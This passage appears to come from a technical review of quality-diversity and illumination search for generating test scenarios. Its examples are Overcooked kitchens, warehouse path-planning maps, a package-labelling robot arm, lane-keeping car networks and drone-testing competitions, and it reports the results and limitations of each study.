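The kitchen constraints don't account for the cooks getting in each other's way. The imaginary flow passes through a cook's tile as if it were empty, so a corridor one tile wide counts as accessible to both cooks, even though either can keep the other out.

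### Measuring workload and fluency

Fontaine and colleagues built some archives around the division of work and one around *fluency*, or how smoothly two partners fit their actions together. They used three measures of the division of work, subtracting the human's count from the robot's for onions carried, dishes carried and soups delivered. If the robot carries all six onions for the two soups, the onion measure is +6, and if each cook carries three, it is 0.

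They measured fluency in two ways. *Concurrent motion* is the share of time in which both cooks are active. *Time stuck* is the number of time steps in which neither cook has moved or turned since the previous step.

The performance score depends first on how many soups the pair delivers and then on how early it delivers them. Most of the searches maximized this score, unlike a search for failures. An elite with very little concurrent motion, for example, is therefore the best kitchen found with that behavior, so its poor coordination is unlikely to come from needlessly long walks.

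One search did look for failures. The researchers ran each kitchen separately with two robots, one that knew its partner's current subtask and one that had to guess it, and maximised the difference between their scores. A low score alone would have been a poor objective, because any robot is slow in a kitchen where the onions are far from the pot.

### What the cooks did in the generated kitchens

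Layout could determine who did the work even when both cooks followed a joint plan made in advance. In some kitchens, the onions, dishes, pot and serving point all lay along one narrow corridor, and the best plan was for the cook who started inside it to do everything. Where both cooks could reach all the objects easily, they shared the work evenly.

With the guessing robot, the cook who reached the onions first sometimes blocked the way and did the whole job. The most fluent kitchens had two pots and two onion dispensers within easy reach. The least fluent had long corridors, and one cook had to wait for the other to come out of them.

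The search for failures found a mistake in the simulated human's rules. In one kitchen, the human picks up an onion in the same time step that the robot drops the third onion into the pot. No pot has room for a fourth. The rules don't cover this case, so the human waits at the pot with the onion and blocks the robot, and the team never finishes.

The robot caused a second failure, in which the two cooks meet in a narrow corridor and get stuck. The simulator moves the human back a step at random, which happens to be towards the onions. The robot infers that the human wants an onion and stays where it is, although the human needs to get past it to fetch a dish. The joystick arm's program made a similar mistake because its estimate also depended partly on a movement the user had not chosen.

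Searching helped less than it had with Mario. In one run of 10,000 tests with the fluency measures, CMA-ME found 624 different kitchens and random sampling of the generator found 563. The difference was statistically significant across five runs of each (p = 0.013). The additional kitchens mostly had narrow dead ends, which a tester would most want to see.

### Twenty-seven people in twelve of the kitchens

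To test how much the archive depended on the simulated partner, the researchers made some of the partner's actions random and measured the kitchens again. They compared the kitchens' order in the two sets of measurements using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. For concurrent motion, the correlation was 0.88 with no added noise, 0.67 when one action in ten was random and 0.34 when half were. For the difference in deliveries, in the kitchens chosen for good performance, it was 0.66, 0.39 and 0.08. Only large differences between kitchens could be expected to hold with real people.

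The user study compared kitchens that differed widely. Twenty-seven people aged 20 to 30 steered the human cook with a keyboard while an experimenter watched by video call. Each played with the same planning robot in twelve kitchens: three with an even division of work in simulation, three with an uneven division, three with high fluency and three with low fluency.

| Measure | Did the groups differ as in simulation? |
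|---|---|
| Difference in onions carried | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Difference in dishes carried | No significant difference |
| Difference in soups delivered | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| Concurrent motion | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Time stuck | No significant difference |

Fontaine and colleagues conclude that the differences seen in simulation carry over to people, but this holds for only three of the five measures. Time stuck did not carry over because people quickly gave way when they met the robot, whereas the simulated partner never gives way on purpose. The archive therefore probably exaggerates how long a real team would stay blocked. Even when people give way, someone still has to wait outside a corridor, which may be why the difference in concurrent motion remained. The study tested only three kitchens from each group, so it provides little information about the kitchens in the middle of the archive.

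Participants perceived the same program differently. One praised the robot for standing aside in a narrow passage and took this as a sign that it was trying to help. Another complained that "sometimes the robot blocked my way". Most said that long, narrow paths made a kitchen hard to work in, especially when there was no other route.

The robot had not practiced in any of these kitchens, so familiarity can't explain the differences. It uses the same method to guess its partner's intentions in every kitchen. A wrong guess does little harm where there are two pots and several routes, but in a corridor it can stop the other cook altogether. Fluency depends on the robot, the partner and the room, so an observer who has seen only one room may attribute an effect of the layout to the robot.

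### Maps that slow down fleets of robots

Automated warehouses can have hundreds of robots, and a planning program has to find each one a collision-free path to its goal. Researchers commonly compare such planners on a standard set of 33 maps. In *QD-MAPPER*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026; first version 2024) generated new maps to look for weaknesses that don't show up on the standard ones.

The map generator is a small neural network that starts from a fixed map and builds up a pattern by repeatedly redrawing each tile according to its neighbours. CMA-MAE searches over the network's weights without using human-made maps as examples. A solver then repairs each map so that all open tiles connect and obstacles cover 30 to 70 per cent of the 32 by 32 grid.

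One measure is the number of obstacles. The other compares how often each possible arrangement of three by three tiles occurs in the map and in human-made mazes. For four planners the objective was computing time, with a limit of 20 seconds. The other two, PIBT and LTF, compute quickly but can leave robots in a deadlock, so the objective was to find maps on which few robots reach their goals. Each search tested 10,000 maps with five sets of starts and goals per map. The researchers then ran selected maps with 200 sets. The table gives one hard and one easy map for each planner, with the share of sets solved in time for the first four and the share of robots that reached their goals for PIBT and LTF.

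| Planner | How it finds paths | Hard map | Easy map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | Searches for the best possible set of paths | 0%: long corridors | 78%: large open area |
| EECBS | Same, but accepts up to 1.5 times the lowest total travel time | 0%: long corridors with one-tile openings | 100%: short obstacles with many gaps |
| PBS | Searches for an order of priority among the robots | 0%: long corridors with one-tile openings | 88%: short obstacles |
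| LaCAM3 | Combines a search with PIBT's rules | 5%: long corridors with one entrance | 98%: wide spaces between obstacles |
| PIBT | Chooses one step at a time by fixed rules | 12%: long corridors | 96%: large open areas |
| LTF | Follows a guide path with a learned policy | 8%: long corridors | 98%: large open areas |

The tests used 50 robots for CBS, EECBS and PBS, 100 for LaCAM3 and 150 for PIBT and LTF, so the rows do not rank the algorithms. Two of the results were new. LaCAM3 had solved 99 per cent of the standard benchmark, so its designers had little reason to suspect that it was weak in narrow spaces. PBS fails on the standard maps by running out of time, but on its hard map it reported that it had found no solution. Once PBS gives one robot priority over another, the first never makes room for the second. In a narrow corridor, there may be no order of priority that gets every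 robot through, even if they could all get through by taking turns to step aside.

Qian and colleagues also searched for maps on which the performance of two planners differs as much as possible. On one map, EECBS solved 95.5 per cent of the 200 sets and PBS solved 69.5 per cent, while on another EECBS solved 56.5 per cent and PBS 96.5 per cent. EECBS had done better on five of the six standard maps in an earlier comparison, but the two performed about equally well on most of the generated maps. LTF had outperformed PIBT on human-designed warehouse maps, but PIBT usually did 5 to 10 per cent better when obstacles covered more than half the map.

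The 200 repetitions make the results for these maps reliable. The explanations are less certain, because the researchers found the patterns by looking at the maps. Widening a single opening in a hard map and running the planner again would test the explanations directly. It is also unclear how often real warehouses look like these maps, whereas the kitchens at least resemble ones that people designed.

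### What a few hand-made layouts can show

Most research on cooperation in *Overcooked* uses five hand-made kitchens, each difficult in a different way. In Forced Coordination, for example, one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pot and serving point, so they must pass things across a counter. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses these five. Fixed kitchens make studies easy to compare, and knowing what each kitchen requires makes failures easier to interpret.

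The kitchen can also determine whether differences in how partners play appear at all. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) paired a varied group of simulated partners with one another and found distinct styles of play in Forced Coordination and one other kitchen, but much more similar behavior in the remaining three.

The problem is worse for agents that learn by practice. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) used two established methods to train agents in a single kitchen, then tested them in 100 new, randomly generated ones. The agents scored zero in all 100. The researchers think such agents learn sequences of moves for one floor plan rather than the task of cooking and delivering soup. Agents that had practised in many kitchens, always with a copy of themselves, also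 cooperated better with unfamiliar partners.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. A method whose agents had trained in the test kitchen scored highest, but people gave better ratings to the agents that had trained in other kitchens. Those agents also bumped into players less often. A high score in a familiar kitchen is therefore weak evidence that an agent is a good partner.

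In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that the benchmark is unsuitable for testing cooperation with strangers. They attribute most failures with new partners in the standard kitchens to situations the agents never met in training, rather than to real difficulty in coordinating. They designed kitchens in which the two cooks know different things and have to communicate.

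In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on cooperation with new partners in *Overcooked*. Nearly all of them vary the partner but not the kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues' agents trained with many partners in many kitchens, and did best in both the five standard kitchens and 100 new ones. But their 73 human participants, like those of Jha and colleagues, played in only two of the standard kitchens. The 100 new kitchens were also chosen at random, which is good for estimating average performance, but they may contain few of the narrow dead ends that a search finds.

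Newer tools make it easier to build test kitchens. For *DuoCook* (2026), coding agents build detailed three-dimensional kitchens from a reference picture. People then refine the kitchens by hand, and a script checks that the required objects are there. The script checks less than the mixed-integer program, which also ensures that the cooks can reach everything.

A few hand-made kitchens can show that a robot can fail, or that one robot beats another in those kitchens. They can't show that it is the better teammate in general, because rankings can change easily with the map, as they did in the comparisons of path planners. Studies with people will always have to use a small selection of layouts, but they can use more than two. Participants in the 2021 study played in twelve kitchens in about twenty minutes. The researchers had picked those kitchens from an archive because they led to different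 kinds of teamwork.

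## A robot and a person working at the same table

The joystick scenarios lasted at most ten seconds, and the kitchens were grids of tiles in a simple game. In 2023, Bhatt and colleagues applied the method to a longer physical task, in which a person and a robot arm handle the same packages. Simulating this task once takes a couple of minutes, so they trained a surrogate model to predict how a scenario would turn out and ran most of the search on its predictions.

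### Labels and stamps

Three boxes stand on an L-shaped table with two separate work areas. The person sticks a label on each box and the arm presses a stamp on each, but they can't work on the same box at the same time. A scenario consists of the boxes' six coordinates. The objective is the time until every box has a label and a stamp, and the simulation stops after 100 seconds.

The simulated person fetches a label, takes a nearly shortest path to the matching box, works there for a fixed time and goes back for the next label. Each box needs a different label, so the person never changes targets on the way, whatever the arm does. The arm can use its stamp on any box, so the arm has to give way.

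The robot's program follows the person's hand and keeps a probability b(g) for each box g that the person might be heading for. Like the joystick arm's program, it plans with hindsight optimization. For each g it works out which box the arm should take if the person really wants g. This is the nearest box that still needs a stamp and isn't g. If g is the only box left to stamp, the arm goes there anyway. The arm's movement is a weighted average of the straight lines to these boxes, and the weight of box h is

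w(h) = sum of b(g) over all g for which the arm should take h.

Suppose no box has a stamp yet, and box 1 is nearest to the arm and box 2 second nearest. If the person wants box 1, the arm should take box 2. If the person wants box 2 or 3, it should take box 1. If the probabilities that the person wants boxes 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 50 and 30 per cent, box 1 gets a weight of 0.8 and box 2 a weight of 0.2. The arm can therefore set off towards box 1 before it is clear which of the other two the person wants.

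At two minutes each, 10,000 simulations would take a single processor core two weeks. The researchers used 16 or more cores, and a search still took 12 to 24 hours. A designer would have to repeat the search after every change to the robot's program.

### Searching the predictions

The surrogate first uses the positions of the boxes to predict two maps of the table, which show where the arm and the person's hand will spend their time. It then uses the maps and the positions to predict the completion time and the measures.

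The search has two loops. The inner loop is an ordinary quality-diversity search, except that it uses the network's predictions instead of the simulator. It fills a temporary archive with scenarios that should be slow and different from one another. The outer loop takes scenarios from this archive, repairs them where necessary and simulates them. It puts the true results into the final archive, retrains the network on them and starts the next inner loop with an empty temporary archive.

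At first the network has been trained on little data, so many of its predictions are wrong. Suppose it predicts 95 seconds for an arrangement that really takes 40. A search for long delays will pick this arrangement because the prediction is high. The simulator then returns 40 seconds, and after retraining the network predicts a shorter time for this arrangement and others like it. In this way the search finds the network's worst overestimates and supplies the data that correct them.

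Underestimates are harder to correct. If an arrangement takes 95 seconds and the network predicts 40, the search may miss it. Keeping a scenario for every cell reduces this risk, because the simulator then receives examples from many conditions, not just those with the longest predicted delays. Nikolaidis also found it important to empty the temporary archive each time. As the network changes, successive inner loops tend to find scenarios for different cells of the final archive.

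The network's errors can also stop the search. The network returns a prediction for any coordinates, even for boxes far off the table, where it has no data. Repair moves such boxes back to the edge of the table, but this alone doesn't keep the search from going farther out. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the repair from the objective. Without this penalty, numerical errors kept every surrogate-assisted run from finishing. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the repair and the penalty but runs the robot's policy in every scenario, without a surrogate.

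### Mazes and Mario levels

The two loops come from an earlier algorithm, DSAGE. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues tested it on two games in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022). In one, a trained agent searches for the exit of a 16 by 16 maze, seeing only the 5 by 5 block of tiles around itself. In the other, a planning program plays *Super Mario Bros.* levels. The researchers wanted valid environments that make the agent behave in many different ways, so the objective was whether a maze had a solution or how much of a level the program completed. The measures were the number of walls and the length of the agent's path in the mazes, and the number of raised tiles and the number of jumps in the levels.

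Testing a maze took 3.5 seconds on average and testing a level took 53 seconds, because the researchers ran each environment several times. The network made about 1.5 million predictions in 90 seconds. MAP-Elites reached a QD-score of 10,481 after testing 100,000 mazes, and DSAGE reached the same score after about 34,000.

Predicting a map of the agent's visits before predicting the measures made the surrogate useful, as did simulating only one scenario from each block of neighbouring cells in the temporary archive. The table gives the QD-scores with and without these features.

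| Version of the algorithm | Mazes | Mario levels |
|---|---|---|
| With both features | 16,447 | 4,362 |
| Sampling only | 14,205 | 4,067 |
| Map of visits only | 14,568 | 2,045 |
| Neither | 11,740 | 1,306 |

In the Mario game, a surrogate with neither feature was worse than using no surrogate. It needed 10,000 simulations to reach 1,306, while CMA-ME without a surrogate needed 5,760.

Sampling probably helped mainly because it let the search correct the network's errors more often. With the same number of simulations, the maze search retrained its network about 220 times with sampling and only six or seven times without. To test whether longer training explained the benefit, the researchers gave the versions without sampling as much training in total. Three of their four scores rose, but all four stayed well below those of the matching versions with sampling.

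The maze agent had always reached the exit in three hand-designed mazes from an earlier study. In one generated maze with very few walls, it got stuck in the top half and ran out of time, yet it solved a cluttered maze with several dead ends. The number of walls is therefore a poor predictor of how difficult a maze is for this agent. In another maze, it saw the exit several times but never found the way around the wall in front of it.

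### Following the network's slopes

The 2023 study has two versions of the algorithm. SAS (surrogate assisted scenario generation) uses CMA-MAE in the inner loop. DSAS, where the D stands for "differentiable", makes use of the fact that a neural network is a formula. The program can calculate how the predicted delay and each predicted measure would change if a box moved slightly in any direction. These lists of changes are the gradients ∇f, ∇m₁ and ∇m₂. DSAS creates a new scenario from an old one by

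θ′ = θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂.

If m₁ is the distance between the boxes, a positive c₀ and a negative c₁ move the boxes so that the predicted delay grows and the boxes come closer together. CMA-ES only has to find good values for the three coefficients, instead of six box coordinates or the nine numbers of a joystick scenario. But the slopes come from the network, so they can point the wrong way where its predictions are poor.

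### Five searches compared

Bhatt and colleagues compared SAS and DSAS with random search, MAP-Elites and CMA-MAE on three tests. The first was the joystick task with two bottles, where the measures were the distance between the bottles and the variation in the user's input. The other two used the labelling task. In one, the measures were the smallest distance between boxes and the highest probability the program gave to a wrong box. In the other, they were the length of the arm's path and the total time the person and the arm spent waiting for each other.

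The table shows average QD-scores after 10,000 simulations. SAS and DSAS had five runs per test, and the other methods had ten. The archives and time limits differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Search | Joystick | Labelling: distance and wrong guess | Labelling: path and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
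| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

In the first two tests, both surrogate methods were significantly better than the other three. Part of their lead over MAP-Elites came from a better optimiser, CMA-MAE. In the joystick task, CMA-MAE without a surrogate scored about 6,200 points more than MAP-Elites, and SAS added another 3,100.

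In the third test, neither surrogate method was significantly better than MAP-Elites. The small random shifts that MAP-Elites makes to the boxes are enough to produce many different path lengths. MAP-Elites was best at filling the cells with short paths and little waiting, where most scenarios have all three boxes in one work area. The surrogate methods found more scenarios with long waits. A small shift of the boxes can easily remove a long wait by making the person's target obvious, which sends the arm to another box.

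Neither SAS nor DSAS was consistently better. DSAS was better in the joystick task, SAS was better in the first labelling test, and the difference in the second labelling test was not significant (p = 0.07). The researchers suspect that gradients help more when a scenario has more parameters, which would fit the joystick result, but three tests are too few to establish this.

The surrogate's advantage over CMA-MAE disappeared when the search could also change the person's speed and rationality. SAS then scored 120,790, CMA-MAE 120,687 and DSAS 106,573. The researchers think these two settings change the person's path much more than the boxes do, which makes the outcome harder to predict. This matters for later tests because a realistic human model would have many such settings.

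Only 2 to 4 per cent of scenarios landed in the cell the network predicted, and the average distance from that cell was roughly 6 to 11 cells. These errors did little harm because scenarios were added to the final archive based on their simulated results. A wrong prediction can waste a simulation or cause the search to miss a real failure, but it can't add a false failure to the archive.

Whether a surrogate saves time depends on how slow the simulator is. In the labelling task, the surrogate methods reached high scores in less wall-clock time. In the joystick task, training and searching the network took longer than the simulations it replaced, so the researchers recommend surrogates only for slow simulations.

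### Surrogates that predict the whole run

Other researchers have built surrogates from records of a learning agent's training. INDAGO, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, uses such a surrogate to predict from the starting conditions alone how likely the agent is to fail. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO with a second objective that rewards differences between test cases. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the run step by step, including the agent's actions, and to estimate from this whether the run ends in failure. They then check the cases with the highest predicted risk in the simulator.

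With 50 simulations per run, the best version of this method found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking agent, compared with 11.2 for the best older surrogate. For an agent that steers a car by camera, it found 12.2, compared with 6.8 for the best older surrogate. For a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, the averages were 21.5 and 17.6, but this difference was not significant.

The better surrogate did badly in the driving task when the search started from known failures and changed them slightly. On average, 36.8 of its 50 roads made the car fail, but 33 of these were exact copies of roads already on record. Xu and colleagues suspect that an accurate network keeps such a search close to known failures, while a poorer network's errors let the search move away from them. Ranking 3,000 fresh random roads gave the 12.2 new failures. A quality-diversity archive offers some protection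 against duplicates because all copies of a failure compete for the same cell.

### How the team lost time

In one scenario from the labelling archives, the person has labelled box 1 and the arm has stamped box 3. The arm still has to stamp boxes 1 and 2 and is nearer to box 2. If the person is going to box 1 or box 3, the arm should take box 2, and if the person is going to box 2, it should take box 1. The program treats the three boxes as equally likely to be the person's goal, so box 2 gets a weight of two thirds and the arm moves towards it. The person is also going to box 2, and by the time the program recognises this, the arm has to travel all the way back to box 1.

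The calculation includes box 1 as a possible target even though the person has just labelled it. Without it, boxes 1 and 2 would each have a weight of one half if the probabilities were equal, and the pull towards the person's box would be weaker. Bhatt and colleagues did not test this change.

In a second scenario, the program guesses correctly but the team is still slow. The probability it gives a wrong box never exceeds about 0.3, no more than each of the three boxes would get with no information. But moving in a straight line from one work area to the other brings the arm close to its joint limits or to hitting itself, so the program has to stop, plan again and move the arm into a different posture before continuing. A search for wrong guesses alone would have missed this failure.

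In a third scenario, the person works on box 1 and then box 2, while the arm works on box 2 and then box 1. Both then need box 3, so one has to wait. The program always sends the arm to the nearest suitable box without accounting for which boxes will be left. If the arm had stamped the boxes in the order 2, 3, 1, it would probably have avoided the wait.

A fourth scenario shows that a wrong guess can be almost harmless. The program gives box 3 a probability of 0.9 because it lies close to the person's path, but the person is going to box 2. The arm slows to let the person pass and then continues to box 3, which was a suitable target anyway. The job takes 77 seconds, about average.

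The researchers also used SAS to look for arrangements in which the team is fast. In one, the boxes stand far enough apart for the program to guess well, and the job takes 38 seconds. In another, they stand close together, and the job takes only 31 seconds even though the program at one point gives a wrong box a probability of 0.8. The arm has such a short way to go that it can easily change its target. A designer who tried only to make the guesses more accurate could therefore miss the easier improvement of placing the boxes so that wrong guesses add little time.

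### Four scenes on a real arm

Bhatt and colleagues recreated all four scenarios with a real arm of the type they had simulated. A depth camera tracked a person's hand as they copied the simulated person's movements. The real arm behaved the same way as the simulated one, so these failures also occur outside the simulator.

The person followed a script, so this was a demonstration and not a user study. As with the joystick arm, it can't show how often the failures would happen, or how long they would last if the person reacted to the arm. The researchers say that a study in which volunteers worked freely with the arm would need a very large number of people, because the failures are rare, and would have to protect the volunteers from unexpected movements.

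### Errors in the robot's model file

While the researchers were developing the labelling task, the search also found mistakes in their software. In some scenarios, the simulated arm couldn't reach a box that the real arm could, because the file describing the robot's links and joints to the simulator contained small errors. The researchers then corrected them.

A search for long delays is likely to find errors of this kind. If the arm can't reach a box, the job never ends and the scenario gets the highest possible score, just as a real failure of the robot's program would. Someone therefore has to replay the worst scenarios to find out why the arm was late.

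## Road shapes that make a lane-keeping network leave its lane

People wrote the programs of the joystick arm and the labelling robot, so researchers could replay a failure and trace it to a particular rule. A neural network that steers a car has learned from examples and contains no such rules. Replaying a failure shows that the car left its lane, but not what about the road caused it. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used quality-diversity search to map the kinds of road on which such a network fails. The paper comes from software testing, where researchers call the method *illumination search* and the archive a *feature map*.

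### A network that copies an autopilot

The network, DAVE-2, follows a design that NVIDIA researchers published in 2016. It turns camera images into a steering angle. Zohdinasab and colleagues trained it in BeamNG, a driving simulator based on a commercial game. An autopilot given the exact course of each road drove 30 random roads at up to 15 miles an hour, and the network learned to reproduce the autopilot's steering from the camera images.

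The test roads all have two lanes of fixed width and run through grass on a clear day, and the car has to stay in the right-hand lane. Scenarios differ only in the shape of the road, which the program stores as ten control points. A smooth curve through these points gives the centre line. The first point is fixed. In the random roads at the start of a search, each later point is 25 metres from the one before.

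To change a road, the program shifts its control points slightly. The new road is valid if its start and end differ, it fits in a fixed-size square, and it doesn't cross itself. If the road breaks one of these rules, the program tries another change. This is simpler than repairing a kitchen with a solver, and it takes little computation because the program can check a road without simulating a drive. The rules don't limit how sharp a bend can be.

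Let w be the width of the lane and d the distance from the car's centre of mass to the middle of the lane. The objective is the highest value during the drive of

d − w/2.

A road's score is the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane minus half the lane's width, in metres. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.5 metres from the middle scores −0.5, and one that strays 2.3 metres scores 0.3. A positive score is a failure, because the car's centre has crossed the edge of the lane. Roads on which the car stays in its lane also get different scores, so the search can progress from near misses to failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues use the opposite sign and minimise the score.

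The search itself is MAP-Elites, starting with the 24 most varied of 40 random roads.

### Choosing measures by looking at roads

Three of the measures describe the road: the radius of its tightest bend, the number of turns, and the number of compass directions it covers. Two more describe the driving: how much the steering angle varies and the car's average distance from the middle of its lane. The program can calculate the road measures from the control points, but it has to run a simulation to get the driving measures.

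For the road measures, the four researchers looked at 40 random roads from above. Two of them independently examined each road, named the characteristics they noticed, and rated the road on each. The group arrived at smoothness, complexity and orientation. The two ratings differed by at most one point for 88 to 96 per cent of the roads, depending on the characteristic. After meeting to settle disagreements, the researchers rated 400 more roads, with one person rating each road.

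They then tried several formulas and kept those that agreed best with the ratings. The correlations were 0.58 for the tightest bend, 0.63 for the number of turns and 0.66 for the directions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The driving measures came from an earlier study of driving quality.

This procedure makes it likely that people will understand the map's axes, but it can't show that these are the properties that affect how the network drives, since the network receives a view of the road from the car, not from above. The assessors also built the tool, so other people might have noticed different properties.

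### Ten hours of driving

Zohdinasab and colleagues tried five pairs of measures, with ten ten-hour runs for each pair. A simulated drive takes minutes, so each run could test only a few hundred roads, far fewer than the 10,000 scenarios in the joystick study. They compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar roads where the car stays in its lane on one but leaves it on the other.

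DeepHyperion found an average of 140 to 213 failing roads per run, depending on the measures, and DeepJanus found 5. Many of DeepHyperion's roads shared a cell, so the number of cells with a failure is more informative. DeepHyperion averaged at least 10.5 such cells for every pair of measures. With the two driving measures, it averaged 53, compared with 5 for DeepJanus. On that map, DeepHyperion filled 112 of at most 625 cells (about 18 per cent), and nearly half of the filled cells contained a failure.

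In a second experiment, on a network that reads handwritten digits, DeepHyperion found misread digits in more than 100 cells of every map within an hour, again more than the methods it was compared with.

DeepHyperion's large lead over DeepJanus on the roads was partly due to how failures were counted. DeepJanus reports only a selection of the roads it has simulated. A follow-up by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, also counted the failures that DeepJanus had found but not reported. With these included, DeepJanus had failures in about as many cells as an improved version of DeepHyperion on two of three maps. Both versions of DeepHyperion still filled more cells in total on all three maps. Illumination search therefore tested the car under more conditions, but its advantage in finding different failures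 was much less consistent.

### Where the car left its lane

An archive keeps only the worst road in each cell, so Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculated how often the car failed across all the roads that the search had generated for each cell. They marked a cell as critical if this failure rate was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. With a 95 per cent interval, five failures on five roads are too few, because the lower end is only 0.57, but eight failures on eight roads raise it to 0.68, which is enough.

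The critical cells were clustered in two of the maps published in the first study. In one, they contained roads where the car drove close to the edge of its lane and the steering angle varied a lot. In the other, they contained roads with at least one very sharp bend where the car drove close to the edge. A third map, which combined the tightest bend with the number of turns, had no region where failure was this likely. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that measures of driving may describe when the network fails better than measures of the road.

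That conclusion is doubtful for the car's position in its lane. A car that leaves its lane has been far from the middle for part of the drive, which raises its average distance, so the measure partly reflects the failure itself. An engineer also can't use this measure to recognise a dangerous road before the car has driven on it. Sharp bends are visible beforehand, and in an example map from the follow-up, the car had trouble on roads with sharp bends whether they had few turns or many.

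A list of failing roads makes such comparisons difficult because it leaves out the roads on which the car did well. Suppose a search tries 40 roads with sharp bends and 8 with gentle ones, and the car fails on 10 of the sharp ones and 4 of the gentle ones. The list contains mostly roads with sharp bends, although the car failed on only 25 per cent of those it tried and on 50 per cent of the gentle ones. A map that records every attempt would show this difference in failure rates. A map with two measures can also show that they matter in combination. In the follow-up, the same variation in steering was associated with failure at some positions in the lane but not at others.

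The search makes new roads by changing elites, so these roads are probably harder than random roads with the same measures. The shares therefore don't estimate how often the car would fail on real roads of each kind.

Engineers can also put the training roads on the same map. When Zohdinasab and colleagues did this in the follow-up, they found many failures in cells with no training roads.

| Measures | New failing cells without training roads | New failing cells where the car had managed all training roads |
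|---|---|---|
| Position in lane and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Position in lane and number of turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Steering variation and sharpest bend | 12.1 | 0 |

The numbers are averages per run. In the last row, every new failing cell lay outside the training data, so adding more varied training roads would be an obvious fix to try. In the middle row, nearly half of the failing cells contained training roads, so training on one road in a cell doesn't guarantee that the network can handle others in it. We should expect large gaps in this study because the network had learned from only 20 roads.

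### Choosing which roads to change

The improved version in the follow-up, DeepHyperion-CS, picks its elites differently. Plain MAP-Elites picks all elites with equal probability, even those whose changed copies never earn a place in the archive. DeepHyperion-CS gives each elite a *contribution score*:

number of its changed copies that entered the archive ÷ number of times the search has picked it.

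Each elite has a score of 1 until the search first picks it. If the search picks it four times and one of the copies enters the archive, its score is 0.25. The search ranks the elites by this score and favours the higher ranks about half the time. Otherwise it picks at random, so it can still pick elites with low scores.

DeepHyperion-CS also caps the objective at 0.1, so the search doesn't spend time replacing one failure with a slightly worse one in the same cell. On the driving network, it found failures in significantly more cells than DeepHyperion on two of three maps, but filled significantly more cells on only one. The researchers ran both versions from the same code to rule out other causes, so the new way of picking elites probably caused the improvement.

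Other road generators are designed to produce varied roads without a map. Blattner, Birchler and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, describe a tool called Frenilla. They argue that distance from the middle of the lane is a poor objective, because good drivers move outwards before a bend. Frenilla instead uses a neural network, trained on 12,561 road segments from earlier simulations, to predict where a car will leave its lane. In each round, a genetic algorithm selects the 3,000 roads with the highest predicted risk, then keeps the 2,000 of these that differ most from the rest.

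When Blattner and colleagues simulated 1,174 of the roads Frenilla generated, about 64 per cent made the simulator's built-in driver fail. They estimate that this gives about 509 failures in two hours of simulation, compared with the 20 to 25 that an older tool, Frenetic, found in a competition with a two-hour limit. But Frenilla needed a large stock of earlier failures to learn from, and the researchers took Frenetic's result from the published report instead of running the tool themselves. By their standard for duplicates, only about 300 of the 1,174 roads were clearly different from the training segments. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which tool would find more new failures when starting without earlier ones.

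### Competitions on equal budgets

Yearly competitions at software-testing conferences give every tool the same simulator and budget. In 2023, six road generators competed, and Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, used a feature map to rank them. The map had four measures, two of the road and two of the driving, each divided into ten intervals. All four came from the work on DeepHyperion-CS. A tool's score was the number of cells in which it found a failure, divided by the number in which any tool found one in any run.

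None of the six tools used illumination search. The winner, CRAG, combines road lengths and curvatures systematically. In three hours it made DAVE-2 fail 6 times on average and the simulator's built-in driver 43 times. Averaged over the two drivers, one run of CRAG reached only about 11 per cent of the known failing cells.

The 2024 competition for drone-testing tools did include an illumination search. Each tool had to place up to four boxes in the path of a camera-guided drone so that it would crash or fly too close to a box. Each could run 200 simulations for each of six flights. The results below are from Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*. Surrealist was the organisers' baseline.

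| Tool | How it searches | Failing tests reported | Total score | Score on hardest flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | Trains a generative network as it tests | 414 | 53.7 | 2.4 |
| TUMB | Adds boxes one at a time in a tree search | 707 | 52.0 | 7.1 |
| CAMBA | Changes two boxes and learns from flight logs | 234 | 41.1 | 0 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Illumination search | 83 | 21.3 | 7.7 |
| AmbieGen | Evolutionary search guided by estimated paths | 358 | 18.5 | 0.9 |
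| Surrealist | Greedy search | 43 | 9.7 | 0 |
| TAIiST | Uses a language model | 88 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

DeepHyperion-UAV came fourth, partly because the scoring favoured tools that submitted many tests. The organisers gave each test up to 5 points for how close the drone came to a box, then divided the points by the flight time and by the square of the number of boxes. They added up each tool's results, counting tests after the twentieth for less and penalising nearly identical flights. On the hardest flight, DeepHyperion-UAV scored more with 10 tests than TUMB did with 135. But it scored nothing on the easiest flight, where it had reported seven failures, and it benefited from the division by the number of boxes because it used only two.

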